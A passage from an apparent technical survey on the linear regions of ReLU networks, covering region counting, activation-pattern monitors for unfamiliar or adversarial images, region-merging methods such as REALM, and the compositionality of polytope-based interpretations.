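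Black and colleagues tested a version of InceptionV1 with batch normalisation, which the original did not have. The small difference they found between classes may therefore be larger in networks without batch normalisation. Repeating their test on such a network, before and after region migration, would show whether it is.

The reason for the migration is also uncertain. Humayun and colleagues note that a function with most of its curvature at the decision boundary should need most of its regions there, but they can't explain why the regions move there so late in training. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reproduced the late drop in the number of regions near the data and began to develop a theory of it.

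### Fewer regions without labels

Training with class labels seems to increase the number of regions. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) compared classifiers with networks trained by self-supervision, which uses no labels. A typical self-supervised method trains the network to give two altered copies of the same image similar representations. Muthivhi and van Zyl counted regions in a flat slice through three images from different classes.

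On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the classifier had 78,178 regions and an accuracy of 80.1 per cent. A network trained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that pushes the representations of different images apart, had 8,080 regions and reached 75.7 per cent. So a network can represent most of the distinctions between classes with about a tenth of the regions.

The number of regions is a poor guide to how well a network separates classes. On MNIST, another self-supervised method, MoCo, produced twice as many regions as SimCLR, but its accuracy was 66.4 per cent against SimCLR's 83.5. A sudden loss of regions can still be an early warning that a network is starting to give every image the same representation. When Muthivhi and van Zyl removed a component that prevents this in a third method, SimSiam, only about 5 per cent of the initial regions remained after some 150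 training steps. The spread of the representations, a more common warning sign, began to decline steadily only around step 400.

### From boundaries back to directions

The latest work from Humayun's group looks at how the affine maps change from region to region. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *GrokAlign*, summarise each region's map by adding up the rows of its matrix. They call the resulting vector the region's centroid, though it need not lie inside the region. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) then proposes that features are directions in the space of centroids rather than the space of activations.

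In a network with one hidden layer, switching on neuron k changes the matrix by cₖwₖ, so the centroid moves by a multiple of wₖ, which is perpendicular to the neuron's boundary. In the three-neuron network, for example, the centroid moves from (1, 1) in region 110 to (−1, −1) in region 111, at right angles to the boundary between them. If many parallel boundaries gather along one edge of a class, crossing them moves the centroid back and forth along a single line, so a concentration of boundaries in input space can appear as a direction among the centroids.

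Walker, Humayun and colleagues tested this on a network that had learned to tell the inside of a star from the outside. The centroids of points along the star's edges fell along separate lines. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, centroids for two kinds of texture also separated along different directions. These examples go beyond the networks' final answers, since ImageNet labels name objects, not textures. But a centroid discards information because it adds up the rows of the map. A map with the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0) has the same centroid as a constant map, although only the first map's output depends on the input.

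## Activation patterns as signals of unfamiliar or adversarial inputs

A classifier assigns one of its classes to every input, including out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in its training data, and it can do so with high confidence. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, gave 10,000 pictures of clothes to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network labelled about 4,000 of them as some digit with a probability of at least 0.95. The perception system of a self-driving car, for example, should detect such inputs.

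If similar inputs usually have similar activation patterns, a pattern far from every pattern seen in training is a warning sign that the input may be unfamiliar or adversarial. This use of patterns requires less than the polytope proposal does, because we only need to know whether a pattern is familiar, not what it means.

### A store of familiar patterns

The basic monitor works in four steps.

1. After training, run the training inputs through the network again and store each one's activation pattern in a chosen layer, with a separate store for each class.
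2. When a new input arrives, record its pattern and the class that the network assigns to it.
3. Find the smallest Hamming distance between the new pattern and the stored patterns of that class.
4. Raise an alarm if this distance exceeds a limit.

Suppose the layer has six neurons and the store for stop signs holds the patterns 110010, 110011 and 100010. A new input with the pattern 110110 differs from these in one, two and two positions, so its distance to the nearest one is 1. Another input, with pattern 001101, differs in six, five and five positions, so its distance is 5. If the limit is 1, the first input passes and the second raises an alarm.

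The limit strongly affects how often the monitor raises an alarm. Six neurons have 64 possible patterns, and a limit of 0 accepts only the three stored ones, so many harmless variations would raise an alarm. A limit of 1 accepts 16 patterns, a limit of 2 accepts 38, and a limit of 3 accepts 56, so at 3 the monitor rarely raises an alarm.

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor of this kind for image classifiers. It stores patterns from a layer close to the output, and only for training images that the network classified correctly. They call the set of accepted patterns for a class its comfort zone.

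A binary decision diagram stores a comfort zone compactly. It is a flow chart that checks one neuron at a time and ends in "accept" or "reject". Branches that lead to the same remaining checks merge, and the chart skips a neuron whose state makes no difference. In the stop-sign example, 110010 and 110011 become the single entry 11001–, where the dash stands for either value. Raising the limit by one means replacing each position in turn with a dash. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron no matter how many patterns the zone contains, but the diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons.

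For larger layers, the monitor can track only the neurons that most influence the class score. This makes it less of a problem that Hamming distance counts every neuron equally.

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka tested the monitor on MNIST digits and German traffic signs. For the digits, they used a layer of 40 neurons. For the traffic signs, they used a quarter of the neurons in an 84-neuron layer and tested only the zone for stop signs.

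| Images | Limit | Images that raise an alarm | Alarms where the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| MNIST | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The MNIST network was wrong on 1.19 per cent of images, so an error is about 27 times as likely as usual when the monitor raises an alarm at limit 2. Multiplying the two percentages in each row shows that the monitor catches about 69 per cent of the network's errors at limit 0, 37 per cent at limit 1 and only 16 per cent at limit 2. The stop-sign percentages are rough, because they are consistent with counts from only 240 images, with six errors among the last eleven alarms. The test used ordinary images from the same source as the training data, so it measures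 how well unfamiliar patterns predict mistakes, but not how well they reveal inputs unlike the training data.

Cheng and colleagues stress that every alarm proves that no correctly classified training image of that class has a pattern within the limit. But an unfamiliar input may still land inside a comfort zone and raise no alarm, because space folding can give distant inputs similar patterns.

### Several intervals per neuron

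When the monitor was moved from standard image sets to a laboratory race track, small changes in lighting set off false alarms. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reduces these by calculating, for each training image, the range of values each monitored neuron could take if the image, or an earlier layer's output, changed by up to a fixed amount. If the range includes values on both sides of a neuron's threshold, the monitor stores a dash for that neuron, which matches either side. An input within the fixed amount of a training image therefore can't raise an alarm. On the track, this cut false alarms from 0.62 to 0.125 per cent of images, or from about one every 16 seconds to one every 80 at ten images a second. The monitor still detected darkness, ice and a construction site at roughly the same rate as before. Some other monitors gave no false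 alarms, but they rarely gave any alarms.

The same paper extends the patterns from one bit per neuron to several. With two bits, three thresholds divide a neuron's values into four intervals, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11 from lowest to highest. The pattern then records roughly how active a neuron is as well as whether it is on.

The finer code has a drawback, which Cheng and colleagues note in their 2023 tutorial: Hamming distance no longer has a physical interpretation. For example, a neuron that moves one interval, from 01 to 10, changes two bits, while one that moves two intervals, from 00 to 10, changes only one.

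### Binary patterns on convolutional networks

A convolutional layer has too many neurons for a decision diagram because it applies the same filters at every position in the image. A layer with 512 channels and 28 × 28 positions has 401,408 neurons. In *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (2022), Olber, Radlak and colleagues reduce each channel to a single number, usually its largest value, and set it to 1 if it exceeds a percentile threshold and to 0 otherwise. They use a graphics processor to compare the resulting 512 bits with those of every training image, and combine the distances from several layers.

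These codes resemble activation patterns but don't identify polytopes. An entry of 1 means that a channel responded strongly somewhere in the image, not that a particular neuron's pre-activation was above zero. Two images in the same polytope can therefore have different codes, and the detector's success provides little evidence about ReLU boundaries.

Detectors are usually judged by AUROC, the probability that a random out-of-distribution input receives a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100 per cent. Olber and colleagues averaged AUROC over 308 combinations of seven image sets. For each combination, they set the detector's threshold with one out-of-distribution set and tested it on another, because a detector tuned and tested on the same kind of unfamiliar image can look better than it is.

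On the VGG-16 network, the binary codes reached 91.4 per cent. The next best method, at 88.4, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation vector lies from the nearest class average, allowing for how activations vary together. On ResNet-50, the codes practically tied with ODIN, a method based on the network's class probabilities, at 85.7 per cent against 85.6. This tie depends on the choice of settings, since those that did best on VGG-16 gave 85.3 on ResNet-50. Among VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the codes did clearly worse than ODIN, at 83.6 against 91.5.

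Speed is a more consistent advantage. Processing an image took 8 milliseconds on VGG-16, compared with 217 for the Mahalanobis method.

The supplementary material by Olber and colleagues (2023) shows that detection accuracy depends heavily on the threshold. In one layer of a network trained on pictures of clothes, a threshold at the 30th percentile separated clothes from digits with 83 per cent accuracy and from random noise with 67 per cent. At the 90th percentile, accuracy was 64 per cent for digits and 79 per cent for noise. No single layer or threshold was best for all image sets.

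The supplement also offers a theoretical reason for using binary patterns. During training, an input changes a neuron's incoming weights only if the neuron is on, so the pattern records which neurons could learn from that input. But the size of the change depends on the activations the neuron receives, so this argument gives no reason to discard magnitudes. The comparison with other detectors also doesn't include the same nearest-neighbour search on unbinarized activations.

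### Ranges inside groups of patterns

A monitor that checks only activation patterns can miss extreme inputs. In the three-neuron network, the inputs (0.6, 0.6) and (1000, 1000) both have the pattern 111, because region 111 is unbounded. If the first is a typical training input, the monitor won't flag the second, although the output falls from 0.8 to −1,998. A monitor that recorded the usual range of each pre-activation would flag it.

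Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring, a method by Yahiaoui and colleagues, groups each class's training inputs into clusters with similar activation patterns. In a fully connected network, it then records the lowest and highest pre-activation of every monitored neuron for each cluster, and these ranges define a box. It scores a new input against the best-fitting box for the class, either by counting the neurons that fall outside their ranges or by adding up how far outside they fall.

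Grouping training inputs by activation pattern helps because a single box around all of them would include large areas with no training inputs. Within one polytope, the box adds flat boundaries to the polytope's own. If a box spans several polytopes, the inputs it accepts form a separate flat-sided region in each.

For convolutional networks, the fraction of active positions in each channel replaces the pattern. The boxes cover these fractions, each channel's minimum and maximum, and the activations of the penultimate layer. In the strongest versions, the final score is an average over classes, weighted by the network's probability for each class.

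The table compares the distance version of this weighted score with three other methods that measure distance in activation space. KNN measures the distance to the nearest stored activation vectors, and RMDS is a stronger variant of the Mahalanobis method. The figures are AUROC percentages on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. Its "near" images show objects similar to those in the training images but from other classes. Its "far" images differ greatly from the training images, for example digits when the training images are photographs.

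| Training images | Foreign images | Bounding boxes | KNN | Mahalanobis | RMDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | far | 95.08 | 92.96 | 89.72 | 92.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 87.55 | 82.40 | 69.39 | 82.92 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 95.07 | 93.16 | 74.72 | 88.06 |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 95.13 | 90.18 | 74.25 | 86.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | near | 90.76 | 90.64 | 84.20 | 89.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.26 | 80.18 | 58.69 | 80.15 |
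| ImageNet-200 | near | 84.09 | 81.57 | 61.93 | 82.57 |
| ImageNet-1K | near | 77.90 | 71.10 | 55.44 | 76.99 |

The boxes score highest in every row, though by only about a tenth of a point on near images for the two CIFAR sets. Part of the lead comes from the class-probability weighting. Without it, the near score on ImageNet-200 drops from 84.09 to 79.93, below both KNN and RMDS. SCALE, a method outside this family that rescales activations before reading the network's output, does better on ImageNet-1K, scoring 96.53 on far images and 81.36 on near ones.

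Yahiaoui and colleagues also varied one ingredient at a time, which helps show what on/off information contributes. With boxes built only from the fractions of active positions, AUROC on far images for CIFAR-10 was 95.83, the highest of any ingredient. On near images for CIFAR-100, the same fractions gave only 72.06, compared with 79.62 for the penultimate activations. How often each channel is on helps to tell a photograph from a digit, but it is a poor guide to whether a photograph shows an unfamiliar kind of object. Distinguishing kinds of object is closer to what interpretability researchers mean by a feature.

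The choice of clustering information mattered much less. On far images for CIFAR-10, clustering by active fractions scored 94.47 and by penultimate activations 94.07. On near images for CIFAR-100, penultimate activations scored higher, at 78.82 against 77.45. So ordinary activations can replace active fractions, the part of the method closest to polytope groups, with little loss in performance.

### Adversarial images

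An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered to make a network misclassify it, usually so slightly that a person sees no important difference. Its activation pattern might still reveal the change, since a wrong answer requires different activity somewhere in the network. Jamil, King and colleagues looked for such differences in ResNet-50 in *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2022). They recorded the state of every neuron in its 17 ReLU layers, about 6.3 million bits per image, for 50,000 ImageNet photographs and altered versions of them.

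One set of altered images came from the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel value by the same small amount, up or down, whichever increases the network's error. The other, DAmageNet, contains images made to cause many networks to misclassify them by drawing the networks' attention to irrelevant parts of the picture.

Jamil and colleagues searched for individual neurons that tend to be on for original images and off for altered ones, or the reverse, instead of measuring distances to stored patterns. Many neurons were no use. In the third ReLU layer, for instance, more than 15 per cent were on for every original image and also on for the altered ones. No neuron separated the two kinds perfectly, but for the gradient attack the best were on about 60 percentage points more often for one kind than for the other. Two neurons in the ninth layer were on for more than 77 per cent of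 the originals and off for more than 77 per cent of the altered images. Three in the tenth layer tended to be off for the originals and on for the altered images.

Combining such neurons by vote makes the detector more reliable. If three neurons were each correct 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be correct about 90 per cent of the time. The detector's actual accuracy was also around 90 per cent, although real neurons' errors are unlikely to be independent.

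This detector needs examples of altered images to find its neurons, so its accuracy doesn't show how well it would detect a new kind of attack. Jamil and colleagues left comparison with other detectors to future work. The selected neurons might respond to the faint speckle that the gradient method adds, whether or not it changes the network's answer. Adding random speckle of the same strength to the original images would test this.

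Christina Cole, a member of the group, continued the work in a 2024 Colorado State University dissertation, *Cracking Open the Black Box*. Cole examined the polytopes around each image instead of the image's own pattern. To measure boundary density around an image, Cole placed pairs of points on opposite sides of a sphere centred on it, counted the neurons whose states differed between the two points, and divided by the distance between them. Cole applied this method to 6,200 pairs of ImageNet photographs and their DAmageNet versions, with radii from 0.001 to 512, and concluded that the geometry contains signals that distinguish original from adversarial images.

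The meaning of such a signal depends on the sphere's radius, because only the smaller spheres describe an image's immediate surroundings. In one pair that Cole examined in detail, the two images were about 496 apart, so the largest sphere around either image would contain the other.

*ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology* (2023) points out that a network gives its input space two kinds of distance, Euclidean and Hamming. The two can give different pictures of how exposed an input is to attack. In one of Cole's small networks, one region was close to the decision boundary in Euclidean distance but separated from it by many tiny polytopes, while another was much farther away with fewer polytope boundaries to cross. By a measure that followed paths from polytope to polytope, the two regions seemed about equally far from the decision boundary. Cole notes that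 Euclidean distance matters more when an attacker can change the image only slightly, so a large Hamming distance from the decision boundary does not protect an input in that case.

### From an alarm to an explanation

A detector can work well without helping anyone understand the network. On the race track, darkness, ice and a construction site all produced the same alarm. We could list the neurons that differ from the nearest stored pattern, but in the stop-sign example we would learn only that neuron 4 is on when it is usually off. This explains nothing unless we already know what neuron 4 represents, and it may suggest several wrong answers if the neuron is polysemantic.

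Detection also does not favour polytopes over directions. If features are directions, an unusual mixture of them also turns on an unusual set of neurons, so both views predict that unfamiliar inputs can produce unusual activation patterns. To support polytope groups as units of meaning, we would need to show that knowing the group nearest to an unfamiliar input helps predict how the network will treat it, beyond what we can predict from nearby activation vectors.

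These experiments all use image networks. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues says that the same ideas apply to transformers, and Yahiaoui and colleagues tested their boxes on two image transformers, where they outperformed every compared method on near images. But for these transformers, both the clusters and the boxes used the output of the last transformer block instead of on/off patterns. Anyone applying these methods to a language model would also have to decide what to store, since every token has its own pattern and the next token comes from a vocabulary of many thousands instead of a short list of classes.

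Detection can even improve when a method ignores which neurons are on. *HAct* (Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, 2023) multiplies each activation entering a layer by each weight it meets and makes a histogram of the sizes of these products. The histogram records how many products are large or small but not which neurons they belong to, so it can't identify a neuron, direction or polytope responsible for flagging an input. With ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the method had a false-positive rate of 0.03 per cent at a true-positive rate of 95 per cent, compared with 20.70 per cent for the best competing method. It did much worse with a small network trained on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, where its AUROC for detecting images of the other two was 67 per cent.

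## The number of regions and ways to reduce it

A detector only has to store the patterns that training inputs produce, but an interpretation should also hold for unexamined inputs, which may fall in any region. So it matters how many regions a network has, how many of them contain data, and whether a shorter list could replace them.

### Counting the regions of one layer

N neurons have 2ᴺ possible on/off patterns, so a ReLU network with N neurons has at most 2ᴺ polytopes. A single layer can reach this limit only if it has no more neurons than inputs. With N neurons and d inputs, the layer's boundaries are N hyperplanes in d dimensions, which make at most

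C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,d)

regions, where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of N. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, take this formula from a 1975 result by Thomas Zaslavsky. The hyperplanes reach the maximum when they are in general position, which for lines in a plane means that no two are parallel and no three meet at one point. Randomly chosen weights and biases almost always satisfy this.

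Adding the boundaries one at a time shows where the formula comes from. The earlier boundaries cut each new one into pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. In the plane, the first line makes two regions. The second line has two pieces and adds two regions, and the third has three pieces and adds three, for a total of seven. The formula also gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, the number of regions in the three-neuron network.

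An MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and 768 inputs. There are 2³⁰⁷² activation patterns, a number with 925 digits. The formula gives a number of regions with 749 digits, so almost all of the patterns are impossible, but the rest are still too many to list. LayerNorm confines the layer's inputs to a sphere, which shortens the count by only about one digit. A trillion tokens could fall in at most 10¹² of these regions, so nearly all of them contain no data.

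### How depth multiplies regions

Adding layers can increase the count much faster than adding neurons to one layer, because a layer can fold its input space. The simplest case has one input and two neurons per layer, combined as

t(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2).

As x goes from 0 to 1, t rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The layer has folded the interval in half, so whatever the next layer does to one half, it also does to the other in mirror image. If the next layer makes the same fold, the output has four straight pieces, with peaks at ¼ and ¾. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces. Ten layers, with 20 neurons in all, make 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, while a single layer of 20 neurons divides the whole line into at most 21.

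Montúfar and colleagues use such folds to prove a general lower bound. If a network has n₀ inputs and L layers, each at least n₀ neurons wide, some choice of weights gives it at least

⌊n₁/n₀⌋ⁿ⁰ × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/n₀⌋ⁿ⁰ × [C(n_L,0) + … + C(n_L,n₀)]

regions, where nᵢ is the width of layer i and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, this is 16² × 16² × 529, or about 34.7 million. The same 96 neurons in a single layer make at most 4,657. An earlier paper, *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013), had shown an advantage for depth mainly in the asymptotic regime.

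Networks with this many regions don't always need long explanations. The 1,024 pieces in the example all come from one fold repeated ten times, so someone who knows this doesn't need a list of them. The bound also applies only to carefully chosen weights. Montúfar and colleagues show that small changes to those weights don't reduce the number of regions, so randomly chosen weights could produce as many, but they note that the probability may be very small.

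### Why trained networks have fewer

Hanin and Rolnick studied the number of regions that a typical network has. They took networks with random weights and biases and bounded the average number of activation regions per unit of volume in a cube of input space. For N neurons in total and d inputs, with N at least as large as d, their bound is

(TN)ᵈ / d!

The number of layers doesn't appear in it. T is a constant that depends on how steep the neurons' responses are and how widely their biases are spread. The theorem has these conditions:

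- The weights have a continuous probability distribution, and so does any set of biases once all the other parameters are fixed.
- Pre-activations don't change too steeply with the input. For every neuron and every m, the average of the gradient's length to the power m is at most Cᵐ for some constant C.
- The biases aren't too concentrated. The joint probability density of any k biases, given all the other parameters, is at most Bᵏ for some constant B.
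- The network has one output and no shared weights, which excludes convolutional networks, and the cube is larger than a certain minimum size.

The bound is easiest to explain along a line. A region ends where some neuron's pre-activation crosses zero, so a neuron creates many regions only if its pre-activation crosses zero many times. This requires either large swings, which need steep slopes, or small swings with a precisely set bias. Both are unlikely in a randomly initialised network. By contrast, the folding network's output rises and falls with a slope of 1,024 after ten folds.

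Training could push the slopes and biases outside these limits, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions during training. They trained networks with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for random points, a task for which extra regions should help. The networks began with about 4,608 regions, matching the theory's prediction of 96²/2. The number rose during training but stayed within a small multiple of its initial value, far below the 34.7 million that the architecture allows. On MNIST, the number of regions in a flat slice through the input space also changed little during training.

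More recently, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, 2026) trained networks with five layers of 25 neurons to approximate a function of two variables. The networks had an average of 6,717 regions, close to the estimate N²/2, which gives about 7,800. Folding could produce at least 140 billion regions in a network of this size.

So depth adds far fewer regions in practice than it could, but the total is still large. A single layer in general position has exactly as many regions as the formula allows, so the 749-digit number for GPT-2 still holds. The bound for deep networks also has the number of inputs as an exponent. The experiments gave numbers small enough to read because they counted regions in only one or two dimensions.

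### Almost every example has its own region

For interpretation, the regions that contain data matter most. He and colleagues use the redundancy ratio, (n − m)/n, to measure how often examples share a region, where n is the number of examples and m is the number of regions they occupy. For 10,000 images, the ratio is 0.01 if they occupy 9,900 regions and nearly 1 if they all lie in one. In the image classifiers they trained, the ratio was close to zero except in very narrow networks.

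This is unsurprising because a layer of 40 neurons that reads the 784 pixels of an MNIST image can have all 2⁴⁰ patterns, or about 18 million for each of the 60,000 training images. More data doesn't fill the regions either. When He and colleagues trained networks on larger samples, the ratio fell. They suggest that a larger sample leads the network to divide the space more finely, and that this outweighs the effect of having more examples.

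This makes it hard to use polytopes as units of meaning. An exact region has one affine map, but it usually contains only one known example, so nobody can tell what the inputs in it have in common. Describing the network region by region then amounts to giving every input its own unit. Merging regions can group many examples that share a meaning, but the merged region generally no longer has one exact map.

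The three-neuron network shows how much merging regions can misrepresent a network's behavior. Regions 110 and 111 differ in one neuron, and together they cover the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The output is x₁ + x₂ in one half of the square and 2 − x₁ − x₂ in the other. By symmetry, the affine map that best fits the whole square is a constant, 2/3. It is wrong by 2/3 at the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), and it shows no effect of the inputs on the output, although they affect it everywhere in the square.

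Some regions can also be merged without error, such as those of patterns 0000 and 1110, which share a map when h₄ is the only output. Real networks may have many regions that can be merged with little error. Plate and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Gamba and colleagues, who found that many regions in trained networks are locally redundant, meaning that their affine functions are similar. These merges are hard to find from binary patterns alone.

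Black and colleagues clustered activation patterns from GPT-2 small by Hamming distance, but they didn't test replacing the network's many maps with one map per cluster, so the error this would introduce is unknown.

### Replacing regions with a few regimes

*REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, September 2026) does measure this effect, although on much smaller problems. It merges a network's regions into 10 to 150 groups, called regimes, and fits a simple model to each.

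1. Train a student network with a single hidden layer of 256 or 512 neurons to imitate the original network, the teacher. This avoids the extra regions that depth can create.
2. Freeze the student and record the activation pattern s of every training input.
3. Choose K central patterns at random from the training data, then adjust them so that inputs lie close to the centres they are assigned to.
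4. Fit a linear model to each regime, with a penalty that favours small coefficients. The prediction for a new input is an average of these models, weighted heavily towards the regime with the nearest centre.

The distance from a pattern s to the centre μₖ of regime k, for a student with n neurons, is

Dₖ = (1/n) Σⱼ [1 + (ω − 1)sⱼ](sⱼ − μₖⱼ)².

If ω is 1 and the centre is a binary pattern, this is the Hamming distance divided by n. Cheng, Na and Li set ω to 2 for most datasets, so a neuron that is on in the input and off in the centre counts twice as much as the reverse.

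The table gives results for hourly bicycle rentals, California house values and forest cover types. The first two rows show root-mean-square error, where lower is better, and the last shows AUROC averaged over classes, where higher is better. The single linear model is a penalised regression for the first two datasets and a logistic regression for the third.

| Data | Regimes | One linear model | REALM | Student | Teacher |
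|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 50 | 203.5 | 142.3 | 90.4 | 89.5 |
| House values | 150 | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.525 | 0.515 |
| Forest cover | 30 | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.991 | 0.995 |

Replacing the teacher with the student increases the error very little, though these teachers had only two hidden layers. Nearly all the increase comes from merging the student's regions. On bicycle rentals, REALM's error is 57 per cent higher than the student's. The regimes retain between about half and three quarters of the student's advantage over a single linear model.

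The number of regimes at which the merged description works best varies, even among small tables of data. On bicycle rentals, the error was lowest with ten regimes, at 134.7, and rose with more because each linear model had fewer examples to learn from. On house values, accuracy kept improving up to 200 regimes, the largest number tested.

On MNIST, REALM nearly matched its teacher with ten regimes. Its regimes grouped digits partly by handwriting, with upright, slanted and thin 1s in different regimes. On CIFAR-10, some regimes separated close-ups of dogs' heads from pictures of their whole bodies. The class labels don't make these distinctions, but the evidence for them is a selection of example images. The linear models also take their input from a convolutional layer, so they don't explain how the network turns pixels into features.

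Cheng, Na and Li also tried to explain why an input belongs to a regime. They trained a linear classifier, the gate, to predict the regime from the input, then used it to assign inputs to regimes and refitted the models. Accuracy fell by at most 1.6 per cent. On house values the gate reproduced the original regimes only roughly, with an AUROC of 0.74, yet predictions improved slightly. Good predictions evidently didn't require regime boundaries exactly where the student's neurons switch, which weakens the case that these boundaries are important.

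The merged description isn't always shorter, either. For house values, the version with a gate has 150 models and 150 gate rows, each with eight coefficients and a constant. That makes 2,700 numbers, compared with 2,561 in the student network, although the penalty sets many of the gate's coefficients close to zero. Merging helps much more with understanding one prediction, which mainly requires one model with eight coefficients, than with understanding the whole network.

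REALM's use of a student network is also a problem for mechanistic interpretability. REALM merges the student's regions, and the student can give nearly the same outputs as the teacher by different internal steps. A regime therefore doesn't predict what changing a neuron in the teacher would do.

### Removing boundaries from the network itself

Plate and colleagues keep the original network and remove some of the boundaries between its regions. Engineers use small networks to stand in for slow simulations of chemical processes, then search for the inputs that give the best output. Each neuron adds an on/off choice to the search, so fewer regions should mean fewer combinations to check.

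Their algorithm runs a large sample of inputs through the network and looks for neurons that rarely switch on or off. If a neuron is on for at most 10 per cent of the sample, the algorithm lowers its bias until it is always off and then deletes it, provided the shift isn't too large. Next, it merges neurons in the same layer whose outputs are almost proportional. Finally, it raises the biases of neurons that are nearly always on until they never switch off. After each change to a layer, it adjusts the biases of the next layer to cancel the average error.

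For five-layer networks with two inputs, the table compares the result with those of two standard ways of shrinking a network by a fifth: deleting the neurons with the smallest weights and briefly retraining, or training a smaller student network from scratch. R² is the share of the variation in the target function that the network reproduces.

| Network | Regions | R² | Seconds to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
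| Original | 6,717 | 0.9997 | – |
| Region-reduced | 5,670 | 0.9875 | 2.7 |
| Smallest neurons deleted | 5,154 | 0.8642 | 91.5 |
| Smaller student | 4,321 | 0.9994 | 764.8 |

The algorithm removed about 16 per cent of the regions, while the average absolute error rose from 0.023 to 0.101. It is very fast, but a smaller student network had fewer regions and was much more accurate. Speed can be decisive for engineers. In tests on a model of biomass gasification, the largest networks had eight layers of 30 neurons. The search did not finish within two hours for any of the original networks of this size trained without a penalty on their weights. With versions that had fewer regions, the whole process took about two and a half minutes on average.

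The gain for interpretation is small. A function of two variables still needs 5,670 regions, and Plate and colleagues didn't try to interpret any of them. The method also discards neurons that are on for up to a tenth of inputs. If such a neuron detects a rare feature, it may be what an interpreter wants to find.

Their results also cast doubt on the number of regions as a measure of difficulty. When they trained the same kind of network with a penalty on the size of its weights, it had 8,560 regions, 27 per cent more than without the penalty. Yet the search for the best input took 10 seconds instead of 147.

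Training methods can also change the number of regions, but having more regions may improve accuracy. *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (Wei, Qi and Shen, 2026) adds a penalty on large pre-activations early in training. Within a region, the distance from an input to a neuron's boundary is the size of the neuron's pre-activation divided by the length of that pre-activation's gradient, so smaller pre-activations tend to bring boundaries closer to the data. On a set of 500 random points in the plane, the penalty produced more regions and better performance. On ImageNet, it improved accuracy early in training and left final accuracy about the same or slightly better. However, the SimCLR network that Muthivhi and van Zyl trained on pictures of clothes came close to a classifier's accuracy with far fewer regions.

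### The obstacle in language models

Nobody has yet shown that REALM or region reduction works on a large language model. REALM's tests used tables and images, and the largest networks that Plate and colleagues reduced had 240 neurons.

The size of the maps would be an obstacle even if the regimes were easy to find. An MLP block in GPT-2 small takes 768 numbers and returns 768, so one affine map has 590,592 entries. The block itself has 4,722,432 weights and biases. Separate maps for eight regimes would have more entries than that, even before counting the rule that assigns inputs to regimes. Merging regions can therefore shorten the description only if there are very few regimes or their maps share parts.

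## Combining meanings: clusters and reusable parts

A list of regions' maps or meanings would be shorter if its entries shared parts. When Black and colleagues published their proposal on the Alignment Forum, a commenter asked how polytopes would help combine a photograph of a duck with whatever represents "this was taken on a sunny day" to get a duck on a sunny day. If features are directions, we can add the sunny-day direction to the duck's activation vector. If features are groups of polytopes, ducks on sunny days are one group and ducks under cloud are another, and neither group contains a separate part for sunshine that we could reuse with a photograph of a boat.

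Sharkey replied that this was one of the major questions to answer before polytopes could be really useful for describing mechanisms. The group had chosen clustering because it wanted regions with one meaning, but that meaning can be a combination of simpler ones, which clustering can't separate. For example, the GPT-2 cluster for spans of time contains both "three years later" and "months ago", without separating years from months or the future from the past.

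### Ten properties

Suppose a photograph can have any of ten independent yes/no properties, such as containing a duck or showing sunshine. A dictionary of directions needs ten entries, and adding up the right ones describes any photograph. A list of clusters needs a separate cluster for each combination of properties, up to 2¹⁰ (1,024) in total. An eleventh property adds one entry to the dictionary but doubles the possible number of clusters.

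Clusters also need more data. If 10,240 photographs are spread evenly over the combinations, each cluster has ten examples, while each property is present in 5,120 photographs and absent from the other 5,120. A combination missing from the sample has no cluster, but we can still make a prediction for it by adding the directions for its properties.

The gap is smaller if few properties occur together. If no photograph has more than two of the ten, there are only 56 combinations. But text and images have far more than ten properties. With 1,000 possible properties and ten present at a time, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations.

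The figure of ten entries depends on the properties being independent. Every duck is a bird, so separate entries for "bird" and "duck" would both be active for every duck. A dictionary trained to keep few entries active does better with "duck" and "other bird", because only one of them is active for any given bird. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies in this way. The resulting parts are therefore partly a product of the method's sparsity objective, rather than of the network alone.

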